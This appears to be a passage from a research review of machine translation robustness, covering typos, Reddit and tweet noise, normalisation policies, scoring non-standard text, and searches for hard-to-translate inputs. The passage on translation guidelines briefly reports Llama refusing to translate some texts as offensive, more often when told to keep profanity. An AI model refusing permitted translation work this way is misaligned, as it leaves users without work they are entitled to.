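| Portuguese | 1.29 → 2.62 | 1.53 → 2.21 | 1.88 → 2.55 | 1.71 → 2.34 |
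| Korean | 1.75 → 2.93 | 2.03 → 3.02 | 6.37 → 7.44 | 4.17 → 5.12 |

The typos added more pieces for OPUS than for the other systems, which may account for some of its losses. But in English, the differences between systems are too small to explain the results. GPT-3.5 used as few pieces as OPUS on clean English and nearly as many on misspelled English, yet it lost far less quality. The extra pieces also make every system slower.

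The Korean results also suggest that similarity between the clean and noisy token sequences is not the main source of robustness. Tower and GPT-3.5 cut Korean into very small pieces, so a typo leaves more of the sequence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the clean sequence and the sequence with swaps was 50.0 for Tower and 39.5 for GPT-3.5, compared with 27.6 for NLLB and 21.6 for OPUS. Yet swaps harmed GPT-3.5 more in Korean than in any other source language, and they harmed Tower more than NLLB.

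Peters and Martins concluded that the cause was still unknown. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* has since identified neurons and attention heads in language models that are especially active when a word is misspelled. Neurons in the early and late layers help repair the typo using nearby text, while those in the middle layers use the wider context. The same neurons and heads also help the model process correctly spelled text. Typo repair could therefore be a by-product of learning to use context, but this doesn't explain why NLLB learned it and M2M did not.

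### Realistic typos and newer open models

Large models may also resist typos because their training text, much of it from the web, is full of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found some indirect support for this in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). They built MulTypo, a program that imitates how people mistype on a physical keyboard. It is more likely to alter long words, never changes numbers or the first letter of a word, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. People judged its English typos natural in 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with 4.8 for random errors of the same four types.

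If models have learned from human typos, realistic errors should do less harm than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this on FLORES-200 and other tasks, and also tried corrections taken from Wikipedia's edit history. Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, got these translation scores in a version with 4 billion parameters:

| Kind of error | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|
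| Random | 35.47 | 30.16 | 24.21 |
| MulTypo | 35.35 | 31.39 | 29.68 |
| From Wikipedia edits | 35.20 | 28.12 | 22.47 |

When errors were frequent, MulTypo's did less damage than random ones, but real human errors from Wikipedia did the most. Zhao and colleagues point out that some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would change the correct translation. The translation results therefore don't establish why these errors did the most damage. At the lowest error rate, which is still several times the rate of misspelling in MTNT, the kind of error hardly mattered.

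The study covered 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Typos lowered average scores in all three families. With 10 per cent typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its average score over all tasks and the largest lost 3.7 per cent, but the Qwen models showed no such trend with size. Training the models to follow instructions improved their scores on clean text without making them more robust. Putting more example translations in the prompt did not help either.

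Typos in other languages did more harm than typos in English, especially in languages with less training data and their own scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian. Peters and Martins' figures show a similar pattern for language models. Tower's slopes for swaps were between −17 and −20 when it translated from English, and between −26 and −29 into English. GPT-3.5 also did better with English sources, though the difference was small except with Korean. NLLB showed no consistent difference. English makes up much of the training text of most language models, so they were probably trained on more misspelled English than misspelled Armenian.

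These models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. No published test appears to measure how well the leading models of 2026 translate misspelled text. GPT-3.5 already lost little from typos in most languages, and Peters and Martins cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-4 handled scrambled text almost perfectly. Today's best models very likely do no worse, at least in widely used languages. This is much less certain for languages with little training data.

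Research on typos has moved on to tasks other than translation. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) inserted keyboard errors, swaps and filler words such as "um" into reasoning problems. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) used MulTypo to add typos to benchmark questions written in the style of second-language speakers. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compared typing errors with errors from voice input.

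### Reddit comments and tweets

Peters and Martins also tested their four systems on MTNT, and fine-tuned OPUS and NLLB on its training data. The COMET scores were:

| System | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 |
| OPUS, fine-tuned | 79.37 | 81.67 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 80.85 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 |

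Without any training on MTNT, Tower did about as well as the fine-tuned NLLB, and GPT-3.5 did better than both. MTNT had been public since 2018, so GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of it.

The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 from English to French was 1.1 points on FLORES-200 and 3.8 points on MTNT. Misspellings can explain perhaps half of the increase. About 2.2 per cent of the English words in MTNT are misspelled, and OPUS had a slope of −71 for swaps in this direction. That implies a loss of about 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. This estimate is rough, because OPUS probably loses more at low error rates than its slope suggests. Slang, topic and style must also have contributed to the wider gap.

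To isolate the effect of non-standard spelling, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly tweets, that people have rewritten in standard spelling. This rewriting, called normalisation, changed 6.9 per cent of the English words, 8.9 per cent of the German and 7.7 per cent of the Spanish. The collection has no reference translations, and Peters and Martins knew of none that combined noisy posts, clean versions and translations, although Fujii and colleagues had built one in 2020 for certain Japanese expressions.

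They therefore used a version of COMET that estimates quality from the source and the translation alone. For each post they translated the noisy source x_n and the clean source x_c, which gave the translations y_n and y_c, and calculated

ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n)

QE is the estimated quality on a 100-point scale. Both translations are scored against the clean source, so ΔQE shows how much worse the translation becomes when the system reads the post as its author wrote it:

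| System | English–German | German–English | English–Spanish | Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The systems rank in much the same order as in the tests with typos, but the differences are smaller. OPUS lost three to six times as much as GPT-3.5 here, compared with 7 to 49 times as much in the typo tests between English and German, depending on the kind of error. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast makes sense, because a system that can recover *noise* from *nosie* cannot necessarily interpret an abbreviation on Twitter.

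The measure also depends on another neural model's evaluation. A simpler check, the BLEU overlap between the two translations, gave a slightly different ranking, with NLLB more stable than Tower in three of the four directions. This is probably because NLLB stays closer to the wording of the source, while Tower changes its wording but preserves the meaning.

### When correcting the source helps

Belinkov and Bisk had found that spell-checking recovered only part of the loss for German and French, and made Czech translations worse. Peters and Martins tested two correctors for English. The first, JamSpell, is a fast spell-checker that uses sequences of three words. The second, mT5, is a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they trained on artificially misspelled text. It can use the whole sentence, but it is much slower and sometimes adds text that has no basis in the input.

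Both correctors repaired most of the damage in FLORES-200. When every word contained a swap, the chrF similarity to the original text was 40.0. JamSpell raised it to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. Dropped letters were the hardest to restore, and JamSpell reached only 63.5 on them.

How much correction helped depended on the translation system. When at least half of the words contained errors, correction by mT5 raised OPUS's score for English-to-French translation by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. On clean text, the correctors did almost no harm. JamSpell lowered the score by at most half a point, and mT5 lowered it by at most 0.11.

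On MTNT, however, correction made every system worse (COMET, English to French):

| Source text | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| Corrected by JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| Corrected by mT5 | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each comment | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |

The comments contain few misspellings, and a corrector trained on other kinds of text can easily mistake slang or a name for an error. Correcting the text with mT5 before Tower translated it improved the translation of 29.2 per cent of the examples and worsened 34.5 per cent. Correcting it with JamSpell improved 9.4 per cent and worsened 23.8 per cent.

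The last row shows how much a system could gain by making corrections only when they help. This is an upper limit, because Peters and Martins used the reference translations to choose the best version. Even so, OPUS would have gained only 1.1 points, less than it gained from fine-tuning.

Normalisation can still be worthwhile when a text departs further from the standard. *ViDia2Std* (2026) reports that rewriting dialectal Vietnamese in standard Vietnamese improved the English translations of every system tested. Some translations were judged worse after the rewriting, but the normaliser caused only 17.5 per cent of these cases. Sometimes the rewritten sentence was standard Vietnamese, but the system translated it less well. More than a third of the cases were errors by the language model that judged the translations.

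### Indonesian tweets

NLLB's good results with typos did not mean that it could translate social media well. Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, tested it on 1,001 Indonesian tweets, which they selected in much the same way as the comments in MTNT and translated into Chinese by hand. They labelled each tweet for ten kinds of noise, from spelling errors to slang, dialect and insults. Grammatical errors were the most common, appearing in 647 tweets.

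They then marked the errors in the translations. A minor error cost 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, and they tripled the penalty for hallucinations. The quality score is

quality = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of source words)

A perfect set of translations would score 100. These are the results for four versions of NLLB, two of which ("distilled") learned by imitating a larger model:

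| Model | BLEU | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, distilled | 11.43 | 2.21 |
| 1.3 billion, distilled | 10.96 | 5.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 12.58 | 10.70 |
| 3.3 billion | 14.04 | 12.17 |

The tweets averaged ten words, so the best score corresponds to almost 9 penalty points per tweet, or nearly two major errors. The largest model hallucinated less often than the smallest, with 67 hallucinations compared to 81 among tweets with slang, and 5 compared to 13 among tweets with spelling errors. But the two models left out parts of the source about equally often.

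Supryadi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to slang and grammatical noise. But these were also among the most common kinds of noise, so they would appear alongside most errors even if they caused none. Many tweets contained several kinds at once. The study also has no version of the tweets in standard Indonesian, so it cannot show how much of the poor quality of NLLB's translations was due to noise.

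### Errors in the instruction

A prompt asking a language model for a translation contains an instruction and the text to translate. Zhao and colleagues put typos only in the text. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) instead altered the English instruction, leaving the source text and the names of the two languages unchanged.

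Schmidtová and colleagues altered four instructions that teams had used in WMT's 2024 competition, such as "Translate this from Czech to Ukrainian". Some versions contained spelling errors ("Tranzlate dhiss from"), while others imitated a learner's phrasing ("Make this text in") or a hurried user ("change lang"). A control version contained random letter errors. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 text segments in each of three language pairs.

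The correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original averaged 0.77 for random letter errors, 0.75 for phonetic spellings, 0.49 for ordinary spelling errors and 0.18 for awkward phrasing. For one of the four instructions, the simplified phrasing tended to improve the translations. These correlations measure how consistently quality fell as the instruction got worse, but not by how much.

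The choice of instruction usually mattered more than the errors in it. Short instructions tended to be safer, but no instruction suited every model. GPT-4o-mini did well with an instruction divided into sections by "###", while the other models tended to copy parts of it into their output.

Schmidtová and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the translations themselves usually changed little. The scores fell mainly because the models added text such as "here is your translation", repeated the source or answered in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini, however, added less text, and its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

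The models could often translate when the instruction was unreadable. Given "Reaajaky fgo trormm" followed by the names of two languages and a sentence, they sometimes returned a clarifying question but frequently produced a valid translation. The language names and source sentence were evidently enough to identify the task.

Software that passes a model's output straight to a reader can't skip an introduction added to the translation, as a person usually can. *TransClean* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that extract the translation from output containing explanations, alternative versions, cultural notes or other additions. If the model has answered in the wrong language or written about something else, the correct result is an empty string, because there is no translation to recover.

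## What counts as a correct translation of non-standard text (2023–2026)

Translators of online comments have to decide how to handle abbreviations such as *tbh*, words without their vowels and swear words with an asterisk in them. They can write out the meaning in standard language or look for an equally non-standard form in the target language. Either can be a good translation, but most automatic scores compare a system's output with a single reference, which follows only one of these policies.

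Take an invented French comment, *jsp pk c tjrs la m\*rde ici*, which in standard French would be *je ne sais pas pourquoi c'est toujours la merde ici*. One translator writes "I don't know why it's always shit here", and another writes "idk y its alwys sh\*t here". These are the BLEU scores of four possible outputs against each of the two references:

| Output | Standard reference | Non-standard reference |
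|---|---|---|
| I don't know why it's always shit here | 100 | 0 |
| idk y its alwys sh\*t here | 0 | 100 |
| idk why its always sh\*t here | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know why it's always closed here | 70.7 | 0 |

The first two outputs mean the same thing, but each scores zero against the other's reference because the only word they share is "here". The third output follows the same policy as the non-standard reference but scores zero against it because it spells two of the words differently. The last output is wrong, yet it scores well above the correct non-standard translations when the reference is standard.

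### Normalising or preserving

That third output illustrates the main argument for standard references. In *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) point out that a translator who reproduces noise has to make arbitrary decisions, such as which letters to misspell or how many times to repeat a vowel. Some forms also have no counterpart in other languages. English *2day* depends on the sound of a digit, and the French slang word *chelou* ("weird") is *louche* with its syllables reversed. Preserving such effects requires translators who know online slang in both languages, and *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) notes that few people do.

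Many non-standard forms carry meaning, which is the argument for preserving them. Nishimwe and colleagues quote a tweet that describes a footballer smiling after a defeat and adds "niceeee". The stretched spelling sounds sarcastic, whereas a plain "nice" could be read as praise. Normalising can also make a text ruder when it spells out masked swear words, as in the standard translation above, because the reader then sees a word that the writer chose not to write in full.

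The better policy depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know what a post is about will probably prefer standard language, while a company that measures customers' feelings needs the tone. Standard references are more practical for testing whether a system has understood the source, because fewer answers are possible. But they are fair only to systems that also write standard language.

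### Reddit comments in two versions

RoCS-MT (Robustness Challenge Set for Machine Translation) follows the standardising policy. It contains 1,922 English sentences from 391 Reddit posts, with translations into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian. Bawden and Sagot searched Reddit for common non-standard forms such as *ppl*, *gr8* and *alot*, used a classifier to discard posts that looked standard, then picked interesting passages from the rest by hand. The search favours the forms on their list, although many of the chosen sentences contain none of them. They also left out insults, sexual content and distressing topics, so the set is milder than much of what people post.

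Bawden then rewrote every sentence in standard English. For example, "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick" became "By the way, I would prefer them really quick." She kept *lol*, because hardly anyone writes "laughing out loud". Professional translators worked from the rewritten sentences, but could also see the originals and her notes on slang and context. They were told to use standard language that matched the comment's tone, and not to use machine translation.

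Researchers can measure how much the non-standard form itself harms a translation by translating the original and a standardized version of each sentence with the same system, then scoring both outputs against the same reference. Fujii and colleagues did this for certain Japanese expressions in MTNT. Some of the difference in scores may still reflect style, since a system that turns *neeeeed* into an equally stretched German word will lose points only on the original version.

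Bawden and Sagot also labelled each departure from standard English. The most common concerned punctuation (1,259 sentences) and capital letters (1,059 sentences). Ordinary misspellings were a small part of the noise, even though the comments were chosen for their non-standard form. Bawden and Sagot labelled 345 of the 28,000 words (1.2 per cent) as spelling errors, compared with 566 words spelled by sound, such as *wot*, and 329 that involved acronyms.

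### How the systems of 2023 did

WMT lets researchers contribute test sets of their own, which the competing systems translate along with the main one. Bawden and Sagot used this to test the 2023 entries, as well as GPT-4, NLLB and several anonymous online services. They ran COMET with each version of the source and kept the higher score. The table gives COMET scores for translations from English, on the 100-point scale, first for the normalised sentences and then for the originals:

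| System | Czech | German | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.7 → 82.5 | 86.9 → 83.7 | 81.8 → 79.3 | 85.8 → 83.8 |
| Online service W | 86.5 → 78.2 | 89.2 → 80.9 | 83.4 → 78.6 | 86.2 → 81.9 |
| NLLB | 83.9 → 79.1 | 83.7 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 75.3 | 82.7 → 77.5 |
| Online service A | 83.6 → 72.4 | 85.8 → 77.1 | 80.6 → 73.0 | 83.0 → 74.1 |
| Charles University, document-level | 84.0 → 69.4 | – | – | – |

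In all four languages, Service W did better than GPT-4 on the normalised sentences and worse on the originals. The contrast is greater for Charles University's system, which was less than 2 points behind GPT-4 on normalised text but 13 points behind on the original comments. As in Peters and Martins' tests with typos, scores on clean text predicted robustness poorly.

BLEU instead ranked service W ahead of GPT-4 on the original comments in every language, by as much as 47.1 to 40.8 in German. Bawden and Sagot suggest that GPT-4 paraphrased more or sometimes used non-standard language, neither of which would match the references. A reference-free version of COMET also ranked GPT-4 first in these four languages, which supports that explanation.

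The references may also have favoured some systems because some translators started from those systems' output, despite the instructions. On normalised German, service W scored 66.0 BLEU, 17 points more than any other system, but it led by less than 2 points in Czech and Russian. Service B led by more than 7 points only in Ukrainian. Translators' use of these services would explain such large leads in one language, but this is only a guess. If it is right, the scores overstate how good the two services were on normalised text and how much they lost on the originals.

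The labels show which kinds of noise caused the most trouble. These are COMET scores for the original comments in Czech, averaged over all sentences that contain at least one example of each kind:

| Kind of noise | Example | Sentences | GPT-4 | NLLB | Service W | Charles University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | – | 1,922 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Stretched words | *neeeeed* | 117 | 81.0 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 66.0 |
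| Shortened words | *intro* | 169 | 79.5 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 61.0 |
| Spelling errors | *wierd* | 261 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| Dropped vowels | *nvr* | 122 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| Contractions | *wud* | 146 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 55.3 |
| Acronyms | *btw* | 277 | 78.5 | 71.8 | 68.2 | 58.3 |
| Spelling by sound | *kwik* | 268 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 52.1 |

Each row covers different sentences, and many sentences contain several kinds of noise, so it is safer to compare systems within a row than to compare rows. Charles University's system was 13 points behind GPT-4 overall, but 28 points behind on sentences with dropped vowels or words spelled by sound. Such spellings are rare in the edited text used to train some systems.

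Systems also tended to handle common forms better than rarer ones. Several understood *tho* ("though"), but *tmro* ("tomorrow") was harder. When systems failed, they often copied the word or left it out. Charles University's system left an average of 1.5 more English words in each Czech sentence when translating the original comments than when translating the normalised ones, compared with 0.14 more for GPT-4.

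One comment says that politics "used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte we neeeeed a return to The Discouuuurrrse". Most systems copied stretched words into their German translations, although most did translate *neeeeed*. Service W left the entire second half in English. GPT-4 translated everything and stretched one word, writing *viiiieeeel höflicher* ("muuuuch more polite"), but it put the other stretched words into standard German. The reference translation has a plain *höflicher*, so this attempt to preserve the style probably lowered GPT-4's score.

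Bawden and Sagot warn that GPT-4 may have been trained on the same Reddit posts. It could not have learned their new translations from the posts, but training on those or similar posts might have made the slang easier to interpret.

Bawden and Sagot tested the systems entered at WMT 2025 on a revised version of the set. They corrected some normalised sentences and references, redesigned the labels, and added alternative references for different genders. "I was tired" has a masculine and a feminine form in Czech, so a correct translation scores lower if its form differs from the reference's. In 2023, only the Ukrainian set had references for both genders. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

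### Four datasets with different rules

In December 2025, Nishimwe and colleagues, a team that includes both creators of RoCS-MT, compared its translation guidelines with those of three other datasets:

- FooTweets has 4,000 tweets about the 2014 football World Cup, translated from English into German for research on sentiment.
- MMTC has tweets in 13 languages, translated into English. Nishimwe and colleagues used the 2,000 French lines.
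- PFSMB has French posts from Facebook, Twitter and forums about video games and health, translated into English. The test set has 777 lines.

One taxonomy has twelve kinds of non-standard language and five ways a translator can handle them. *Normalise* means writing the standard form, *copy* means leaving the item unchanged, and *transfer* means finding an equivalent in the target language, such as French *mdr* for *lol*. None of the guidelines include the last two, *omit* and *censor*, but language models often leave things out or tone them down.

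All four datasets correct grammar and spelling, copy emojis, web addresses and user names, and translate open profanity as profanity. They differ on the other seven kinds:

| Kind | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched words | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Unusual capitals | Normalise | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Abbreviations (*gonna*, *u*) | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |
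| Acronyms (*tbh*) | Normalise, if natural | Normalise, if natural | Transfer | Transfer |
| Hashtags and subreddit names | Copy | Copy | Transfer | Transfer, if part of the sentence |
| Unusual punctuation | Normalise | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Masked swear words | Normalise | Normalise | Normalise | Transfer |

Where the FooTweets and PFSMB guidelines did not mention a kind of noise, Nishimwe and colleagues inferred the rule from the translations, so actual practice may be less consistent than the table shows.

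Nobody in this group wants to reproduce misspellings, so the choice of policy should make little difference to tests with typos, such as those of Belinkov and Bisk or Peters and Martins. The choice matters mainly for forms that people use on purpose, which are also the ones that still cause trouble for many systems.

### Telling the model which style to use

A conventional system like NLLB has one style, but a language model can take instructions. Nishimwe and colleagues turned each dataset's rules into a list of twelve guidelines and put it in the prompt. They then used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Tower, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to translate every dataset without guidelines, with its own guidelines and with those of the other three.

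Two of the three models were of little use for this comparison. Tower largely did not follow the guidelines, which changed its COMET scores by at most 0.6 points. Llama refused to translate some texts as offensive, and did so more often with the guidelines. On PFSMB, its refusal rate rose from 3 per cent without guidelines to as much as 8 per cent with them, probably because every list included an instruction to keep profanity. Llama's scores on FooTweets fell by up to 6 points.

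Gemma did adapt to the guidelines. On RoCS-MT, the other datasets' guidelines lowered its score, and PFSMB's lowered it most. On the other three datasets, every set of guidelines raised its score, and those from the less standardising datasets generally helped more than RoCS-MT's. Gemma did not always score highest with a dataset's own guidelines, as its best score on FooTweets came with PFSMB's.

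The largest improvement, about 9 points on MMTC, came mostly from copying user names rather than from handling slang. Many of these tweets begin with a list of user names. There are 88 names per 100 lines, and without guidelines Gemma kept only 11 of them. All four guideline lists included an instruction to copy user names. The dropped names also explain why NLLB, which kept them, had scored up to 10 points higher than the language models on this dataset.

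On RoCS-MT, the matching guidelines raised Gemma's score by only 0.21 points, too little to be meaningful. Gemma already corrected grammar, spelling, abbreviations and capitals without being told to. One example from the study shows a much larger gain. For "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn", Gemma left out "literally" without the guidelines and scored 82.5, but with them it reproduced the French reference exactly and scored 97.4.

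Other examples show that a higher score need not mean that the model followed the guidelines better:

- In the tweet with "niceeee", the German reference has *schööön*. Gemma first kept "niceeee" in English. With guidelines that told it to preserve stretched words, it wrote a plain *nett* ("nice"), and its score rose from 78.3 to 86.7.
- A French tweet uses a vulgar phrase for an unpleasant awakening. Gemma wrote "a rough awakening" without guidelines and "a shitty wake-up" with them. The second is much closer in tone to the reference ("a pain in the ass of a wake-up"), but the score hardly changed, from 72.7 to 73.0.
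- In a French post, *stoplé* is a phonetic spelling of *s'il te plaît* ("please"). Gemma translated it as "stopped" both with and without guidelines, yet the score rose from 63.0 to 68.3.

Trying to preserve style also caused new errors. Gemma wrote "my life is sad rn now", which repeats "now" because *rn* means "right now". It also sometimes repeated letters endlessly or added swear words that were not in the source. Some of the instructions conflict, since a model that corrects all spelling cannot also keep *niceeee*. Nishimwe and colleagues gave no example translations in the prompt, though examples might have made the rules clearer.

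The results for individual models come from small systems, and only Gemma provided much evidence about the effect of guidelines. In the version published in 2026, Nishimwe and colleagues extend the experiment to six language models. They again conclude that scores are highly sensitive to the guidelines and improve when the guidelines match the dataset.

### Ways to score both styles fairly

When style does not matter, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend using either a metric that needs no reference or several references that differ in how standard their language is. In the invented French example, using both references would give the first two outputs full marks, but the BLEU score for "idk why its always sh\*t here" would still be zero. That output mixes wording from the two references, so none of its three-word sequences appears in either.

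Nishimwe and colleagues also tested COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. It gave Gemma similar scores whichever guidelines were in the prompt, as it should if all styles are equally acceptable, except that PFSMB's guidelines, which standardise the least, produced the lowest scores. They attribute this to the metric's difficulty with very non-standard text. That is plausible, but translations like "sad rn now" are worse, so the metric may have been partly right.

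When a particular style is required, they recommend giving the translation model explicit guidelines and having a second language model judge the output by the same guidelines, which would make the expected answer clear to both. Their experiments did not include such a judge, so its reliability on slang and stretched words remains to be shown.

The annual WMT competition has moved in a similar direction. WMT (2026) announced that each text in that year's task would come with instructions, and that ignoring them would count as a translation error. The instructions could ask a system to reproduce slang like "tbh", stretched words like "yuhuuuuuu" and punctuation like "WHAT?!?!", or to turn a slangy post into formal language. Whether a translation should keep "yuhuuuuuu" could therefore depend on the instructions. The organisers also planned to have people rate nearly all the systems, and to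 do without human reference translations for many language pairs.

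## New searches for inputs that defeat the strongest systems (2025–2026)

By 2025 the standard tests had become so easy that they could no longer separate the best translation systems. Suppose one system makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of sentences and another in 2 per cent. On a test of 500 sentences they would make about 5 and 10 serious mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If harder sentences raised the rates to 20 and 40 per cent, the counts would be about 100 and 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

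Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, noted that systems were translating recent benchmarks almost perfectly. They released improved versions of Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the WMT organisers also started deliberately choosing harder texts.

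The new searches mostly look for correctly written text that systems still translate badly, because typos already had little effect on large language models. A newly found text has no reference translation, so the automatic searches depend on metrics that score a translation using only the source text.

### Searching the web for difficult topics

It is hard to guess which topics a system will translate badly. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that may translate texts on Baroque music theory well but fail on concrete masonry because of its specialised vocabulary. They therefore use a program to find the difficult topics by trial.

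A language model repeatedly splits broad subjects such as law and science into narrower ones until it has about 3,200 topics. To test a topic, the model uses Google Search to find a passage about it. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 then translate the passage from English into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro rates each translation from 0 to 100, and the passage's difficulty is 100 minus the average rating.

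Testing 25 passages for every topic would take about 75,000 rounds. To avoid this, the team treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and wants to find the ones that pay best without wasting coins on the rest. Their most efficient method, called ε-greedy, makes a random choice at each step:

- With probability ε, it tests a topic that it has not tried yet.
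- Otherwise, it tests another passage from the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, unless that topic has reached a fixed limit.

After 4,500 passages, or 6 per cent of the total, the ten topics it had picked were on average within 0.1 points of the ten hardest.

The hardest topic was the difference between a prison and a jail, with a difficulty of 39.5. Leasehold estates (29.6), reversions of property (29.5), removal jurisdiction (21.2) and victim impact statements (21.0) came next. The hardest part of WMT's 2025 test scored 17.3, although its passages were four to five times as long, and no part of FLORES scored above 5.

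All five topics come from law, mostly English and American law. Some of these terms have no exact counterpart in countries with different legal systems, so even a good translator would have to explain them or use an approximate term. The difficulty score is calculated without human translations, so it cannot distinguish passages that machines translate badly from passages that nobody could translate neatly.

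An automatic classifier attributed 48 per cent of the errors in 250 difficult passages to terminology, 42 per cent to accuracy and 5 per cent to fluency. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues take these figures to show where the best systems fail. But the figures are weak evidence about other kinds of text, because the search ended in property law, where errors in legal terms are to be expected.

The choice of metric also matters a great deal. The team repeated the search with MetricX, a neural metric from Google, and with the average of both metrics. These are the difficulty scores of the topics each search had found after 6,000 steps:

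| Metric guiding the search | Difficulty according to MetricX | Difficulty according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini | 12.7 | 23.2 |
| Average of both | 15.3 | 18.0 |

Gemini rated the topics found with MetricX alone as slightly easier than WMT's 2024 news (6.4). The search had evidently found texts that MetricX scores incorrectly. Averaging two unrelated metrics makes this less likely, though both could still score the same text incorrectly.

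A topic's difficulty depended more on the target language than on the system. One system's ten hardest topics ranked, on average, between 10th and 48th in difficulty for another system. The ten hardest topics for one target language ranked from about 20th to 345th for another language.

### Rewriting text step by step

A program can make existing text harder to translate instead of searching for text that is already difficult. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts about how they look for weaknesses and imitated their process. A language model receives a sentence and its translation, rewrites the sentence to cause an error, and then receives the new translation. After ten rounds, the method keeps the version whose translation scores worst on a metric. For example, it changed "Another one has been found!" to "Another rabbit hole of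 lies was found!"

The rewritten sentence only has to make sense. It may differ in meaning from the original because the metrics compare the new translation with the rewritten source. Michel and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example does not allow the source's meaning to change.

Rewriting WMT sentences lowered Gemini's average rating of the translations from 89.8 to 67.5. It also lowered the naturalness of the English, as judged by a language model, from 92.9 to 82.7. When the model started without a sentence, the translations were rated even lower, at 45.4, but naturalness fell to 29.8 and the texts covered far fewer topics.

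Part of the difficulty was specific to the targeted system. The rewrites of WMT sentences lowered the targeted systems' scores, averaged over two metrics, by 12 to 19 points. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which none of the rewrites targeted, fell by 6 to 7 points.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, by Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, returned to the gradient methods of 2018. Their program computes gradients through Sentinel instead of through a translation system, so it never has to translate anything during the search. At each step it replaces single words or subwords to minimise

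loss = D + 20 × F + 50 × C

D is Sentinel's predicted translation quality, F is a penalty for ungrammatical text, and C is a penalty that keeps the candidate sentences similar to each other. A simple version swaps only whole words. A more elaborate version has two phases. The first can use any English subword, which often produces nonsense. The second repairs the text by minimising perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model.

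In the published example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase turned this into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Sentinel rates the result as much harder to translate than the original, although there is no obvious reason why such a plain sentence would be.

Kalikman and colleagues then had three systems translate 200 texts into five languages, and scored the output with a version of COMET called xCOMET. People rated 25 of the English texts, and their translations by NLLB, on a scale from 1 to 5:

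| English text | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Whole-word search | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Two-phase search | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The two-phase search also worked on strong systems, lowering xCOMET by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.13 for NLLB. But human raters scored the grammar of the rewritten English texts 1.6 points lower than the originals, and the quality of the translations only 0.4 points lower, a drop that could be due to chance. Perplexity did not reflect the worse grammar, as it was about the same for the rewritten texts and the originals.

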